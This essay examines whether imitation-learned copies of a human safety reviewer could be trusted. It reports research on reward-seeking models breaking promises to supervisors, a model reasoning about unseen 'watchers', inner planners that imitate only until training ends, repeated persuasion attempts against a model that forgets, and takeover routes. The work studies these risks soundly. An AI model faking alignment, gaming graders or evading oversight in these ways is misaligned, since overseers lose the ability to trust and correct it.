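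Developers now use this idea to train language models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that agents trained on an expert's records moved further from the recorded situations as a task went on. To correct this, it has the trainee start a task and the expert finish it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) alternates between expert and trainee within a task, and reports consistent gains for two small software engineering agents. The experts in both papers are other models, which can label situations continuously. The reviewer would have to work through thousands of the copy's half-finished audits, including confused ones that she would never have produced and that her colleagues did not vet her on.

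### When the person's policy is among the candidates

The T²ε bound starts from the error rate at a single step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, looked at whole tasks instead. The usual training penalty adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each of the person's actions. This is equivalent to multiplying those probabilities, so the penalty depends on how probable the model makes the whole sequence. A model that tends to slip somewhere in a long task gives the person's complete, correct recordings a lower probability, which increases its penalty.

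Suppose training chooses among M candidate policies, one of which is exactly the person's, using n recordings of complete tasks. Foster and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

H² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / n

Here H² is the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))². The sum is over every course x that the whole task could take, where p(x) is the probability of x when the person does the task and q(x) is its probability when the copy does. The number of steps does not appear in the bound.

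With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.01, the bound on H² is 2 × ln(100,000,000) / 10,000, or about 0.0037. If the person never does something, the copy's entire probability of doing it counts toward H². The copy therefore has at most a 0.37% chance per task of doing anything the person never does, whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000.

That would be good enough for much routine work, but it is about 3,700 times the one-in-a-million rate the laboratory wants for sabotage. Guaranteeing the lower rate would take about 37 million recordings. At 10 tasks a day, the reviewer would need about four years to make 10,000 recordings and nearly 15,000 years to make 37 million. The copy may do much better than the guarantee, but the laboratory would need other evidence to know that it does.

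The recordings also have to cover complete tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) proves that when training covers only single steps but the model must chain many of them, no guarantee can in general be independent of the number of steps. Records of the reviewer's short daily reports would therefore not support the same guarantee for a month-long audit. If her choices vary and losses can occur at every step, the number of recordings needed to keep the total loss below a fixed amount can still grow with T².

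Foster and colleagues also show that when the candidates include the person's policy and use the same rule at every step, live correction can't improve on ordinary behavior cloning in general, though it can help with particular tasks. In one example, the expert's first move is very hard to copy, but a poor first move is easy to correct at the second step. A copy trained with DAgger can learn the correction without learning the first move, and still score as well as the expert. But that copy no longer acts like the person, so the laboratory would have to trust the score instead.

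In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking body and an Atari game, the imitator's average loss did not noticeably increase as the sequences of actions got longer. It did increase in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex expert. In every experiment, the expert and the imitator were neural networks of the same design. The imitator's network was therefore able to represent the expert's policy, which nobody can guarantee when the expert is a human.

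### When none of the candidates matches the person

A learner is misspecified if none of its possible models exactly matches the person's policy. Training can then choose the wrong model, however much data it has. Suppose the learner has only two possible models of the reviewer in the 100-step audit. Copy C acts exactly as she does, except in the one audit in 1,000 that arrives in an unusual format. In that audit, it is only a thousandth as likely as she is to take each of the actions she takes. Copy D is slightly careless in every audit, whatever the format. At each step, the reviewer is equally likely to double-check a figure or move on, but Copy D double-checks only 45% of the time.

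| | Copy C | Copy D |
|---|---|---|
| Average penalty per audit, beyond that of a perfect copy | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Largest difference from her in the probability of any event | 0.1 percentage points | 38 percentage points |

Training selects Copy D because its penalty is lower. Copy C rarely fails, but each failure adds a large penalty at all 100 steps. Over the whole audit, however, Copy C is much closer to the reviewer. In a 10-step audit, training would still select Copy D, but its largest difference from her would be only 13 percentage points. If her own policy were a third candidate, its extra penalty would be zero, and training would select it given enough data.

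Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that even when one candidate is close to the person over the whole task, the usual penalty can select another whose squared Hellinger distance from the person is larger by a factor proportional to the horizon. They also prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can always avoid such a factor. The second proof is limited because its candidates use a separate rule for each step, whereas a language model uses the same network throughout. The best candidate's distance in that proof is also only about 2⁻ᵀ, so it would still be tiny after being multiplied by the horizon.

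The recordings contain enough information to choose well. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that compares candidates over whole recordings and limits the influence of any one recording. With enough data, it would choose Copy C. But the method is impractical for large models. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can avoid the growth entirely for one simple family of models.

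In *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argue that the growth comes from the choice of measure. They use KL(person‖copy) over the whole task, which training is designed to reduce. By that measure, training does nearly as well as the best candidate however long the task is, provided no candidate gives the person's actions extremely low probabilities. The error from limited data does grow with the length of the task, but more recordings reduce it.

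The two results are compatible. Copy D is the better copy by Xu and colleagues' measure, but that doesn't make it safe, because KL divergence adds up from step to step and even the best candidate's total can grow with the length of the task. Copy D's total is 0.05 nats over 10 steps and 0.5 nats over 100. By the formula given earlier, a copy with a divergence of 0.5 nats could have a 39% chance of doing something the person never does.

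A neural network trained to imitate a real person is almost certainly misspecified. We have no reason to think that any setting of its weights would reproduce the person's probabilities exactly, and the person may remember parts of the history that the network can't use. A larger network may come closer, but it also adds more candidates. If we count every setting of a network with a billion 16-bit weights as a candidate, ln M is about 11 billion, and the theorem gives no guarantee with 10,000 recordings. Networks usually learn from much less data than such a count would imply they need, but a laboratory that counts on this is relying on experience with networks rather than on the theorem.

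### Steering wheels and robot arms

A copy can exactly reproduce a person's discrete actions, such as approvals or written words, but it can only approximate continuous ones, such as steering angle or grip. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors in tasks with continuous actions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, an error that grew by 10% at each step would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

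Errors can grow over a long sequence of actions even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two possible worlds, each with an expert whose actions keep that world stable but would destabilize the other. The recordings don't show which world the copy is in. Any simple controller that fits them well makes one of the worlds unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing led to larger errors than the learned controllers at first, but smaller errors than any of them by the end.

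Some common robotics techniques avoid the problem, such as committing to 4 or 8 actions at a time or recording the expert in a wider range of positions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) supports both techniques. The copy of the reviewer reads and writes text, so the exponential result doesn't apply to it directly. The result would matter for a copy of a scientist who operates laboratory equipment by hand.

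### How language models do on long tasks

The agents in recent studies don't copy particular people, but developers would probably build a copy of a person from the same kind of model. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. This pattern is closer to the 4.9 in the table above than to the 0.1, and it is worse in one respect because the error rate rises during the run.

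Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested 10 openly available models in 23,392 attempts at 396 tasks, which would take a person anywhere from less than five minutes to more than two hours. In software engineering, the average share of the work that the models completed correctly fell from 90% on the shortest tasks to 44% on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 74% to 71%. Task length is therefore a poor guide to a copy's reliability unless the laboratory also knows what kind of task it is. An extra memory system did not help any of the 10 models on long tasks, and it hurt some.

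Sometimes a model keeps working competently on the wrong thing. *Staying on Task* (2026) gave models jobs such as sorting long lists of identifiers. As the input grew from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 55%. Models often produced lists that were in the correct order but didn't match the ones they had been given. A reader who checked only whether the output looked sensible could easily miss this error.

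Averages can also hide sudden collapses. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. Meltdowns were not clearly connected to how full the model's memory was. Khanal and colleagues found signs of meltdown in up to 19% of a model's runs. The strongest models had the highest rates, apparently because they tried more ambitious plans. A laboratory that watches only a few long runs might never see a meltdown.

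According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that AI agents can now complete longer tasks mainly because they have become more reliable and better at correcting their errors. Better recovery reduces ordinary losses from long tasks, but it doesn't help if the first error is approving something dangerous.

### Staying in character

A copy might do each step of a task competently but gradually stop acting like the person. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep their usual assistant manner during long programming sessions. The researchers took snapshots of a real session at 12 points and asked models unrelated questions, such as what their favorite programming language was. An assistant that normally says it has no preferences might now answer "Python". For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless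 text of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 3, the real session made 17 of 23 models at least 0.30 points less like their usual selves.

Across 57 sessions, the shift had appeared by a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly, so it did not build up as compounding error would. Its size is uncertain because five AI judges disagreed even about the direction of the average change. In a later round of tests, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. A short reminder of how the assistant should behave largely restored its manner. Stating a preference is harmless, but the result suggests that a lab that tests its copy only in fresh conversations may be testing a somewhat different character from the one that does the work.

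How far a model drifts from its usual character also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three models' internal activity in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual character when coding or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI and self-awareness. A model imitating an AI safety researcher would often have to discuss such questions.

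Training a model on a person's words seems to make its imitation more consistent over long conversations. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated speakers in long civic meetings and measured how accurately a classifier could identify which speaker a model was playing. Between early and late turns, the classifier's accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for models that had only instructions, and by 0.080 for models trained on the speakers' words. Later turns were often easier to attribute, apparently because the growing transcript looked more like the training data. A long history can therefore help a copy stay in character if that history resembles the person's own records.

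## Asking a copy many times, choosing among its answers and joining copies

The problem with long tasks comes from differences between the copy and the person, so an exact copy would not have this problem. But a laboratory can use even an exact copy in ways that nobody could use a person. It can reset the copy after every answer and ask the same question 10,000 times, train it further to earn a high score, or join thousands of copies into one organization. Each of these uses violates premise 5, which requires the laboratory to use the copy as it used the person.

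### Asking until the answer is yes

The reviewer clears a report with a missing log file 2% of the time. A team that wants its incomplete report cleared can't get far by asking her again, because she remembers the report and would wonder why it had come back. But if the laboratory resets an exact copy of her after each answer, the copy won't remember the earlier requests. The chance of at least one clearance is 51% after 35 tries and 87% after 100. The copy acts just as she would on any single try, but the team ignores the refusals and uses the clearance.

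Selection can have the same effect when everyone means well. Suppose the laboratory draws n independent answers and keeps the one it scores highest. It can keep a particular answer only if at least one draw produces it, so if the copy gives that answer with probability p, the chance of keeping it is at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

Selection can therefore multiply the probability of any kind of answer by up to n. Choosing the best of n answers from an exact copy raises the ratio bound from 1 to n. An answer that the copy gives with probability 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 draws, and the laboratory keeps it if no other answer scores higher.

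Whether choosing among a copy's answers does harm depends on the scoring. Suppose the copy writes a bad safety argument 10% of the time and the scorer always recognizes one. The best of 10 drafts is then bad only if all 10 are, which happens once in 10 billion times. But suppose one draft in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it more convincing, so the scorer ranks it first. Choosing the best of 10 then raises the chance of selecting a flawed draft from 0.1% to 1%, and choosing the best of 100 raises it to 9.5%. Bowkis and colleagues had the same worry about training for approval.

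### Limiting selection on purpose

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a method of selection with a built-in limit, which she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by how well they are likely to score, then picks at random from a top fraction, such as the top tenth. The top tenth consists of the highest-ranked actions that together make up a tenth of the probability under a trusted distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each action.

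A laboratory could approximate this by drawing N answers from its copy, ranking them and picking one at random from the best N/10. An answer with probability p comes up Np times on average, and each of those draws has at most a 10/N chance of being the pick. The chance of ending up with that answer is therefore at most 10p, however many answers the laboratory draws. For an answer that the copy gives once in 10,000 times and that always ranks first, the two methods compare as follows:

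| Answers drawn | Chance of keeping it if the laboratory takes the best | Chance if it picks from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.1% |

The same limit applies to average harm. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that a quantilizer drawing from the top tenth of answers does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as following the trusted distribution, and one drawing from the top hundredth does at most 100 times as much. No other method with the same limit gets better results. For instance, taking the best of 10 answers also multiplies probabilities by up to 10, but the answers it picks rank at the 91st percentile on average, compared with the 95th for a quantilizer drawing from the top tenth.

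A quantilizer avoids some strange ways of getting a high score. A system told to reduce cancer rates could do so by making another fatal illness more common. People would almost never propose this, so a quantilizer based on their proposals would rarely choose it. It would also rarely hand its work to a system that maximizes the score, if people would consider that bizarre.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the distribution the quantilizer samples from. If an inexact copy clears 1% of the sabotaged reports that the reviewer would always reject, a quantilizer based on the copy might clear 10%. Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that when the quantilizer chooses separately at each step, the limit on how much it can raise an action's probability multiplies across steps. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps and the person would take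 each with probability 10%, which gives the whole plan a one in a million chance. If each step ranks in the top tenth, the quantilizer takes all six every time. Ranking complete plans instead would keep the chance to at most 10 in a million, but the laboratory would then have to score whole courses of work in advance.

### Persuading a copy that forgets

Someone with access to the copy can also vary the question. Suppose an attempt to talk the reviewer into clearing a dangerous report has a 1% chance of working. If it fails, she is on her guard and may tell a colleague. If each failure halved the chance that the next attempt would work, the chance of ever succeeding would stay below 2%, no matter how many times someone tried.

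If the laboratory resets a copy after each attempt to persuade it, the copy remembers none of the attempts, but the persuader remembers them all and can learn from the failures. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is about 99%. Existing AI models have a similar weakness, since a model may comply with a request it usually refuses if someone makes enough separate attempts.

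The laboratory could restore some of the reviewer's protection by adding earlier attempts to the copy's history, because an exact copy would grow suspicious as she does. It could also stop after a few attempts. With five, the chance that at least one succeeds is 4.9%. Neither measure would work against a thief who could practice on a stolen copy in private. The thief could search for a message that persuades the copy 90% of the time. If the copy is exact, the same message would also persuade the reviewer 90% of the time, because she would not have seen the earlier attempts.

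### Training the copy to earn a score

Selection discards most of what the copy produces. Reinforcement learning instead changes the copy so that it produces high-scoring outputs in the first place. Developers usually add the penalty described earlier, which subtracts a constant, β, times KL(system‖copy) from the average score. The ideal result then gives each output x a probability proportional to

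copy(x) × exp(score(x) / β)

If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, an output that scores 1 gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over one that scores 0. This is a softer form of selection, and the penalty limits its strength.

The penalty keeps the system close to the copy, but not necessarily to the person. If the copy performs some act 0.5% of the time and the person never does, a system that performed the act every time would be only ln 200, or 5.3 nats, from the copy. Someone who just used the copy would see the act about once in 200 times, but training for a score can make it the system's normal behavior if the act scores well.

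Cohen and colleagues proved in 2024 that even an ideally careful imitator leaves openings like this. Their imitator considers every computer program that might describe the person. It starts by weighting the programs by length, halving the weight for each extra bit, then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts the record.

For any program that describes the reviewer well, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, such as the first report to arrive on a February 29. After that, the second program does whatever earns the highest score. The two have made the same predictions so far, so the record can't be used to tell them apart. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program's length, the second program has about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the first one's weight.

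Left to itself, the imitator would make the switch about once in a million times after the event. A system trained for a score could make it every time, with a total divergence from the imitator of 20 × ln 2, or about 14 nats. Most of this divergence would come at the start, because once the history contains the new behavior, the imitator gives more weight to the second program and predicts more of the same. Even a limit of 0.01 nats per decision allows 14 nats over 1,400 decisions. The 20 bits are an invented figure, and a real switch might need many more. But the divergence needed doesn't depend on how long the task is or how safely the person behaved.

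More recordings barely help. Each new event on record rules out one trigger, but another that is only slightly more complicated can replace it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite their developers' enormous datasets.

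Nobody can build an imitator that considers every program, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to real models. Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model has similar loopholes in the experiment where Mixtral played a teacher and often fell silent. They let the trained teacher diverge from the original model by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. Much of that divergence came in the first few replies. After that, staying silent added little divergence, because the original model assigned a high probability to a silent teacher staying silent. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model over the 20-nat teacher in 89% of pairs, and over the 10-nat teacher in 85%.

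Lengthening the conversations while keeping the same total budget lowered the average divergence per token but did not make the teacher behave more normally. Silence was about as common as in shorter conversations with a budget of 10 nats, and more common with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token. They also note that the experiment didn't test their theory's assumption that behavior that earns nearly the highest score is usually simple.

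Their remedy is to measure divergence from the learner that asks for help. Since that learner is never more likely than the person to take any given action, limiting a system's divergence from the learner also limits its divergence from the person. In theory the learner asks less and less often, since the cubed probabilities that it asks at each step have a finite sum over all time. But a limit that rules out radically inhuman behavior may also stop the system from doing much better than people.

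### What training for a score favors

Training a model with rewards can make it a less faithful copy, even when the rewards are harmless. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models in a game where a key usually opens a chest but the player sometimes has to switch to something else. Before reinforcement learning, models with enough exposure matched the frequencies in their training text to within two percentage points on average. Reinforcement learning moved them toward the best decision, closing 74–95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible player. But where switching was rarely rewarded during training, they chose the usual action more often and did worse than before.

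A habit that starts out rare can become dominant if it gets more reward than the alternatives. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict a behavior's growth from its initial frequency and how far its score exceeds the average. A related equation for reward, fitted to a single training run, predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. If a behavior starts at 1 in 10,000 and each round of training doubles its odds, it passes 50% after 14 rounds. It has to appear in the training samples first, but developers who draw 10,000 samples will probably see it.

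Other habits can spread with it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated a simple learner with a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it was correlated with rewarded actions and less common when the correlation was negative. If the reviewer's best reports are also her most confident ones, a copy rewarded for good reports might become more confident in general. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They hope to find the pressures that favor harmful traits and address those pressures directly.

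One such trait is trying to please whatever assigns the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

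A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A copy of the reviewer might change in the same way. It would start by keeping promises as often as she does, but after enough training for a score, it might keep them only when it expected a reward.

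The result may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The variety of training tasks may also matter, because a trick that works in one kind of task earns no reward in the others, while working out what the grader rewards can earn it in all of them. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it starts out very rare. Developers can also reward better traits. OpenAI found that a small share of training data rewarding beneficial behavior improved a model's alignment well beyond the situations in that data.

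### Joining many copies

The plan by Christiano that Yudkowsky criticized in 2018 is called iterated amplification. It starts with a person and a weak AI assistant. The person splits a hard question into parts, gives them to many instances of the assistant and combines the answers. This amplification step should let the group answer harder questions than the person could alone. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole group at higher speed, and the cycle repeats with many instances of the new assistant. The hope is that each round adds ability without losing the good intentions of the round before.

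An organization staffed by 10,000 exact copies of the reviewer would produce each outcome with the same probability as one staffed by 10,000 people just like her. But no such organization has existed, and her colleagues vetted her working alone. Suppose an experiment would release 100 units of a toxic gas, and the safe limit is 10. The organization splits the plan into 50 parts that release 2 units each, and gives each part to a different copy. Each copy correctly finds that its part is below the limit and clears it, but no copy sees the full plan, which the reviewer would have rejected.

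Yudkowsky's main objection was that if good people each carry out one small step of a computer's calculation and nobody sees the whole, their goodness doesn't make what the computer does good. Letting them depart from the rules wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to do so. He imagined workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. As a group they might somehow apply an advanced method for training neural networks, but none of them could judge whether the group was using it for good or ill.

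Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimizes for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that doesn't introduce it, and repeat. He wasn't relying on a rule that aligned parts make an aligned whole. Yudkowsky also worried that a large enough group might in effect run a search for whatever its members approve of, and that such a search would learn to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that aligned members could carry out a misaligned search, and that the plan works only if amplification can add ability without a misaligned search.

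A search like this could start by accident. Suppose the person puts each question to 10 assistants and keeps the most convincing answer, and developers train the next assistant to imitate the kept answers. After four rounds, the new assistant answers as if someone had picked the most convincing of 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 answers from the original. An answer that the original gave once in 10,000 times can now have a 63% chance of appearing, although the person never compared more than 10 answers at once.

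The two men also disagreed about what short-lived workers can achieve together. In the version they discussed, each imitated person works for at most a day, because developers couldn't collect enough examples of people working for a month. Yudkowsky thought a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do good things, but he wasn't sure people of below-average intelligence who lived for one day each would ever invent the wheel. Christiano thought even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions humanity faces. He saw this as a disagreement about how far people can divide thinking into separate pieces, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

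## Situations the person was never observed in

Safety research is most useful on questions nobody has answered yet, so a copy of a safety researcher would soon meet situations unlike any in the record of that person's behavior. An exact copy would still act as the person would, but any copy we could actually build has only learned to match the record. Many different policies match it, and they can act differently in new situations.

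Suppose 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the log file is there, cover everything relevant about a report. That makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible kinds of report. The reviewer makes about 25,000 decisions in ten years, so even if every report were of a different kind, over a million kinds would never have come up. A policy can clear or reject each of these and still match her whole record. The copy's decisions on them depend on its inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to produce some policies rather than others that fit the record equally well. Training methods usually favor simple policies, which is why a copy can handle new reports at all, but the simplest policy that fits the record may not be hers.

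Some odd behavior in new situations is therefore likely, but it isn't necessarily dangerous. In a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith compared AI systems with image classifiers, which can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus when a person wouldn't be fooled. He argued that a system can behave strangely on some new inputs without doing so on the inputs that matter, or in a way that leads to a grab for power. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why the strange behavior would occur on those inputs and take that form, and several people have tried to do so.

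### Planning without the person's limits

People make many decisions by imagining where each option would lead. David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, reasons that a flexible model trained on such decisions should learn to plan much as the person does, but probably not exactly. For example, the person may look only a certain distance ahead, and the model may learn to plan without that limit.

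Suppose the reviewer considers only the effects of a decision over the next six months. Taking control of every team's computers would require 10 units of effort at once and save her 1 unit a month. Leaving aside her other reasons not to do it, she calculates a net loss of 4 units (6 − 10 = −4) and decides against it. A copy that plans as she does but without the six-month limit would see a net gain from the eleventh month on and would go ahead. If the effects of every decision on record fell within six months, she and the copy would have agreed every time.

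Krueger was very unsure how much this matters. He noted that such mistakes might be fairly harmless, and that developers could restrict the model so it can't learn to plan.

Cohen and Hutter respond to a version of the argument that says "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is simpler to learn than "achieve it as a human would". They point out that the model has to fit the whole record. An account in which the reviewer acts like a person in most situations and like a perfect planner in a few is more complicated than one in which she always acts like a person. Even very careful human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like seizing control of the world to ensure success.

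This is a good reply to the fear of a planner with no limits, because people show their limits in ordinary life, as the reviewer does when she goes home each evening. The reply is weaker when the record doesn't show where a limit lies. If all the recorded consequences arrived within six months, a copy that looks ten years ahead fits the record as well as one that looks six months ahead. The laboratory could reduce this risk by recording decisions in which the reviewer turned down a large but distant benefit.

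### Imitating only while training lasts

A system might also agree with the person because agreement serves some other aim. Cohen and Hutter adapt this argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues whose own examples involve reinforcement learning. Suppose a network being trained to imitate the reviewer develops an internal planner with its own goal. The planner predicts that if the network's output differs from the reviewer's, training will change the network's weights and perhaps the planner's goal. It therefore makes the network imitate her until training ends, then pursues its goal. Checking the network against the record wouldn't reveal this, because its output matches hers in every recorded case. Hubinger and colleagues argued only that something like this might happen.

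Cohen and Hutter doubt that the planner would form the necessary beliefs about surviving training. Training preserves a planner only if it helps the network predict the person, and the planner can do that by understanding only the current calculation. It has never observed its choices affecting a world that lasts beyond the next weight update. These beliefs would make the planner more complicated without improving the network's predictions.

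They also doubt that the planner could protect itself during training. Its only job would be to approve the output of the part of the network that imitates the reviewer, and that takes no intelligence. Training would therefore tend to replace the planner with a fixed "yes" or use its weights for something more useful. Because the planner could only approve or not approve, it would have little control over how its own weights change.

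Both replies are less certain for real networks. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the reply about self-protection depends on a network's design, and that they trust such arguments less than ones that hold for any design. For instance, the same weights might do both the imitating and the planning. Cohen and Hutter answer that a network trained to recognize both pictures and music would gradually lose its skill with music if developers stopped training it on music. But the loss could be slow, because training changes a weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would affect the penalty. If the planner's "yes" is so firm that small changes wouldn't alter it, the weights behind it would hardly move. Many developers also shrink all the weights slightly at each step, which gradually removes parts that do nothing, but only experiments could show whether this removes such a planner.

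The planner could have beliefs about its own training, because language models learn from text that describes how developers train such models. Carlsmith showed his audience a transcript in which an OpenAI model, considering whether to cheat on a task, wrote that there might be "watchers" who couldn't see its internal reasoning. Reinforcement learning had shaped that model, so it wasn't a pure imitator, but it could clearly represent facts about its own situation.

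For an ideal predictor that considers every program, the corresponding risk comes from the kind of program described earlier, which switches to another goal after some new event. If each of 1,000 new events carried a one-in-a-million risk of a switch, the total risk would be about 0.1%. The predictor would very probably keep imitating her, as Cohen and Hutter conclude, but the laboratory couldn't promise a one-in-a-million failure rate on that basis.

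In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues are also fairly hopeful about prediction. They think pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive planner, partly because prediction is such a simple goal. They hope tools for inspecting networks can deal with the remaining risk.

### Four other routes to a takeover

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that predicting people well requires deciding what to think about, so an advanced imitator needs a part that makes those decisions to improve accuracy. He concluded that this part would try to gain control over humanity's resources, since that would help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part could model its choices as affecting only the calculation it belongs to, or as affecting a computer on Earth and everything that computer can reach. Both models fit its whole experience, because engineers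 build computers so that calculations don't have side effects on the outside world, but the first is much simpler.

The part may know a great deal about Earth, since it helps to predict people who live there, but Cohen and Hutter argue that this knowledge covers only what actually happens. An agent also has to know what would happen if it chose differently, and adding that knowledge always makes its picture of the world more complicated. Their argument would be weaker if developers kept training a copy on events that its own outputs had helped to cause, because those events would show its outputs changing the world.

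In 2023, Yudkowsky pointed out that a system able to simulate a human making plans must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but say that a planning routine only produces a plan from a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of their effects. It could work out which emails would get computers manufactured, but no factory would start work until something sent the emails. An imitator would use the routine to find out what the person would plan, and then output what the person would do.

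A 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen suggests another route, in which an imitator treats its text as part of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues it as such stories usually go. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless somebody sets it up on purpose. Even then, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. This answers the fear of extinction but is less reassuring for the laboratory, because a human author could easily write the part of a reviewer who secretly clears sabotaged reports, which requires no superhuman plan.

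In 2016 Christiano put forward, as possibly correct, an argument that begins with an ideal predictor considering every explanation of its data, including that intelligent beings in another world are broadcasting it. Such beings might broadcast data like ours so that the predictor gives weight to this explanation, then insert a false prediction when it would give them influence here. Cohen and Hutter object that the beings would have to guess which world is ours, out of all the worlds worth influencing, and which person in it to imitate. An explanation that picks out our world directly has to single out the same world and person but doesn't need the beings, so it is simpler. If it weren't, we should believe that such beings were producing our own experiences. Christiano's argument matters more for ideal predictors than for the laboratory's copy, since a present-day network could hardly simulate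 a civilization.

### Learning from new work

A researcher who spends years on a new problem develops ideas and habits of thought that nobody had at the start. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that most language models, by contrast, retain nothing between conversations by default. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that imitation can't close this gap in practice.

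In Byrnes's example, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) is trained on the moves of another AI system as that system learns the video game Breakout from scratch over a million rounds by changing its own weights. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and use it to predict the system's next moves. To match the system's further improvement, the transformer would have to work out the effect of millions more weight changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks an ideal predictor could do this, because the system's learning method is one of the programs it considers, but that a transformer could not. Similarly, he expects language models to be good at imitating a person as they are today, or after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics, but not over the years in which the person builds a field that is missing from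 the training data.

Commenters objected that a model can write notes to itself and build on them later. Byrnes replied with another thought experiment, which nobody had run. Developers remove every trace of linear algebra from a model's training data, then give the finished model several textbooks on the subject. He predicted that the model couldn't extend the subject, because understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and a transformer's number of layers limits how many such steps it can take each time it reads the text. He thought notes would only make the textbook longer. One commenter suggested that models might learn to write explanations suited to their own early layers, and that research on AI may not need so many new concepts, because models already know the established ones.

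Even if models can learn new fields, the laboratory needs its copy to draw the same lessons the reviewer would. Developers could let the copy keep learning by another method, such as training on the results of its work, but its behavior would then come partly from that method. One critic of imitation describes an agent that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts. If the agent then continues to learn from its score, it will soon stop being kind to them. A defender of imitation replied that developers could also train a copy to imitate how a person learns. They would need records of how the reviewer changed over many years, and she has only one career to record.

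### Asking for research from the future

Another approach is to have a model predict what the person will have written after those years of learning. Hubinger and colleagues discuss having a model predict what will be on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in 2050. This has the problem Wentworth saw with his own future posts, because the model has to predict who or what will be writing by then.

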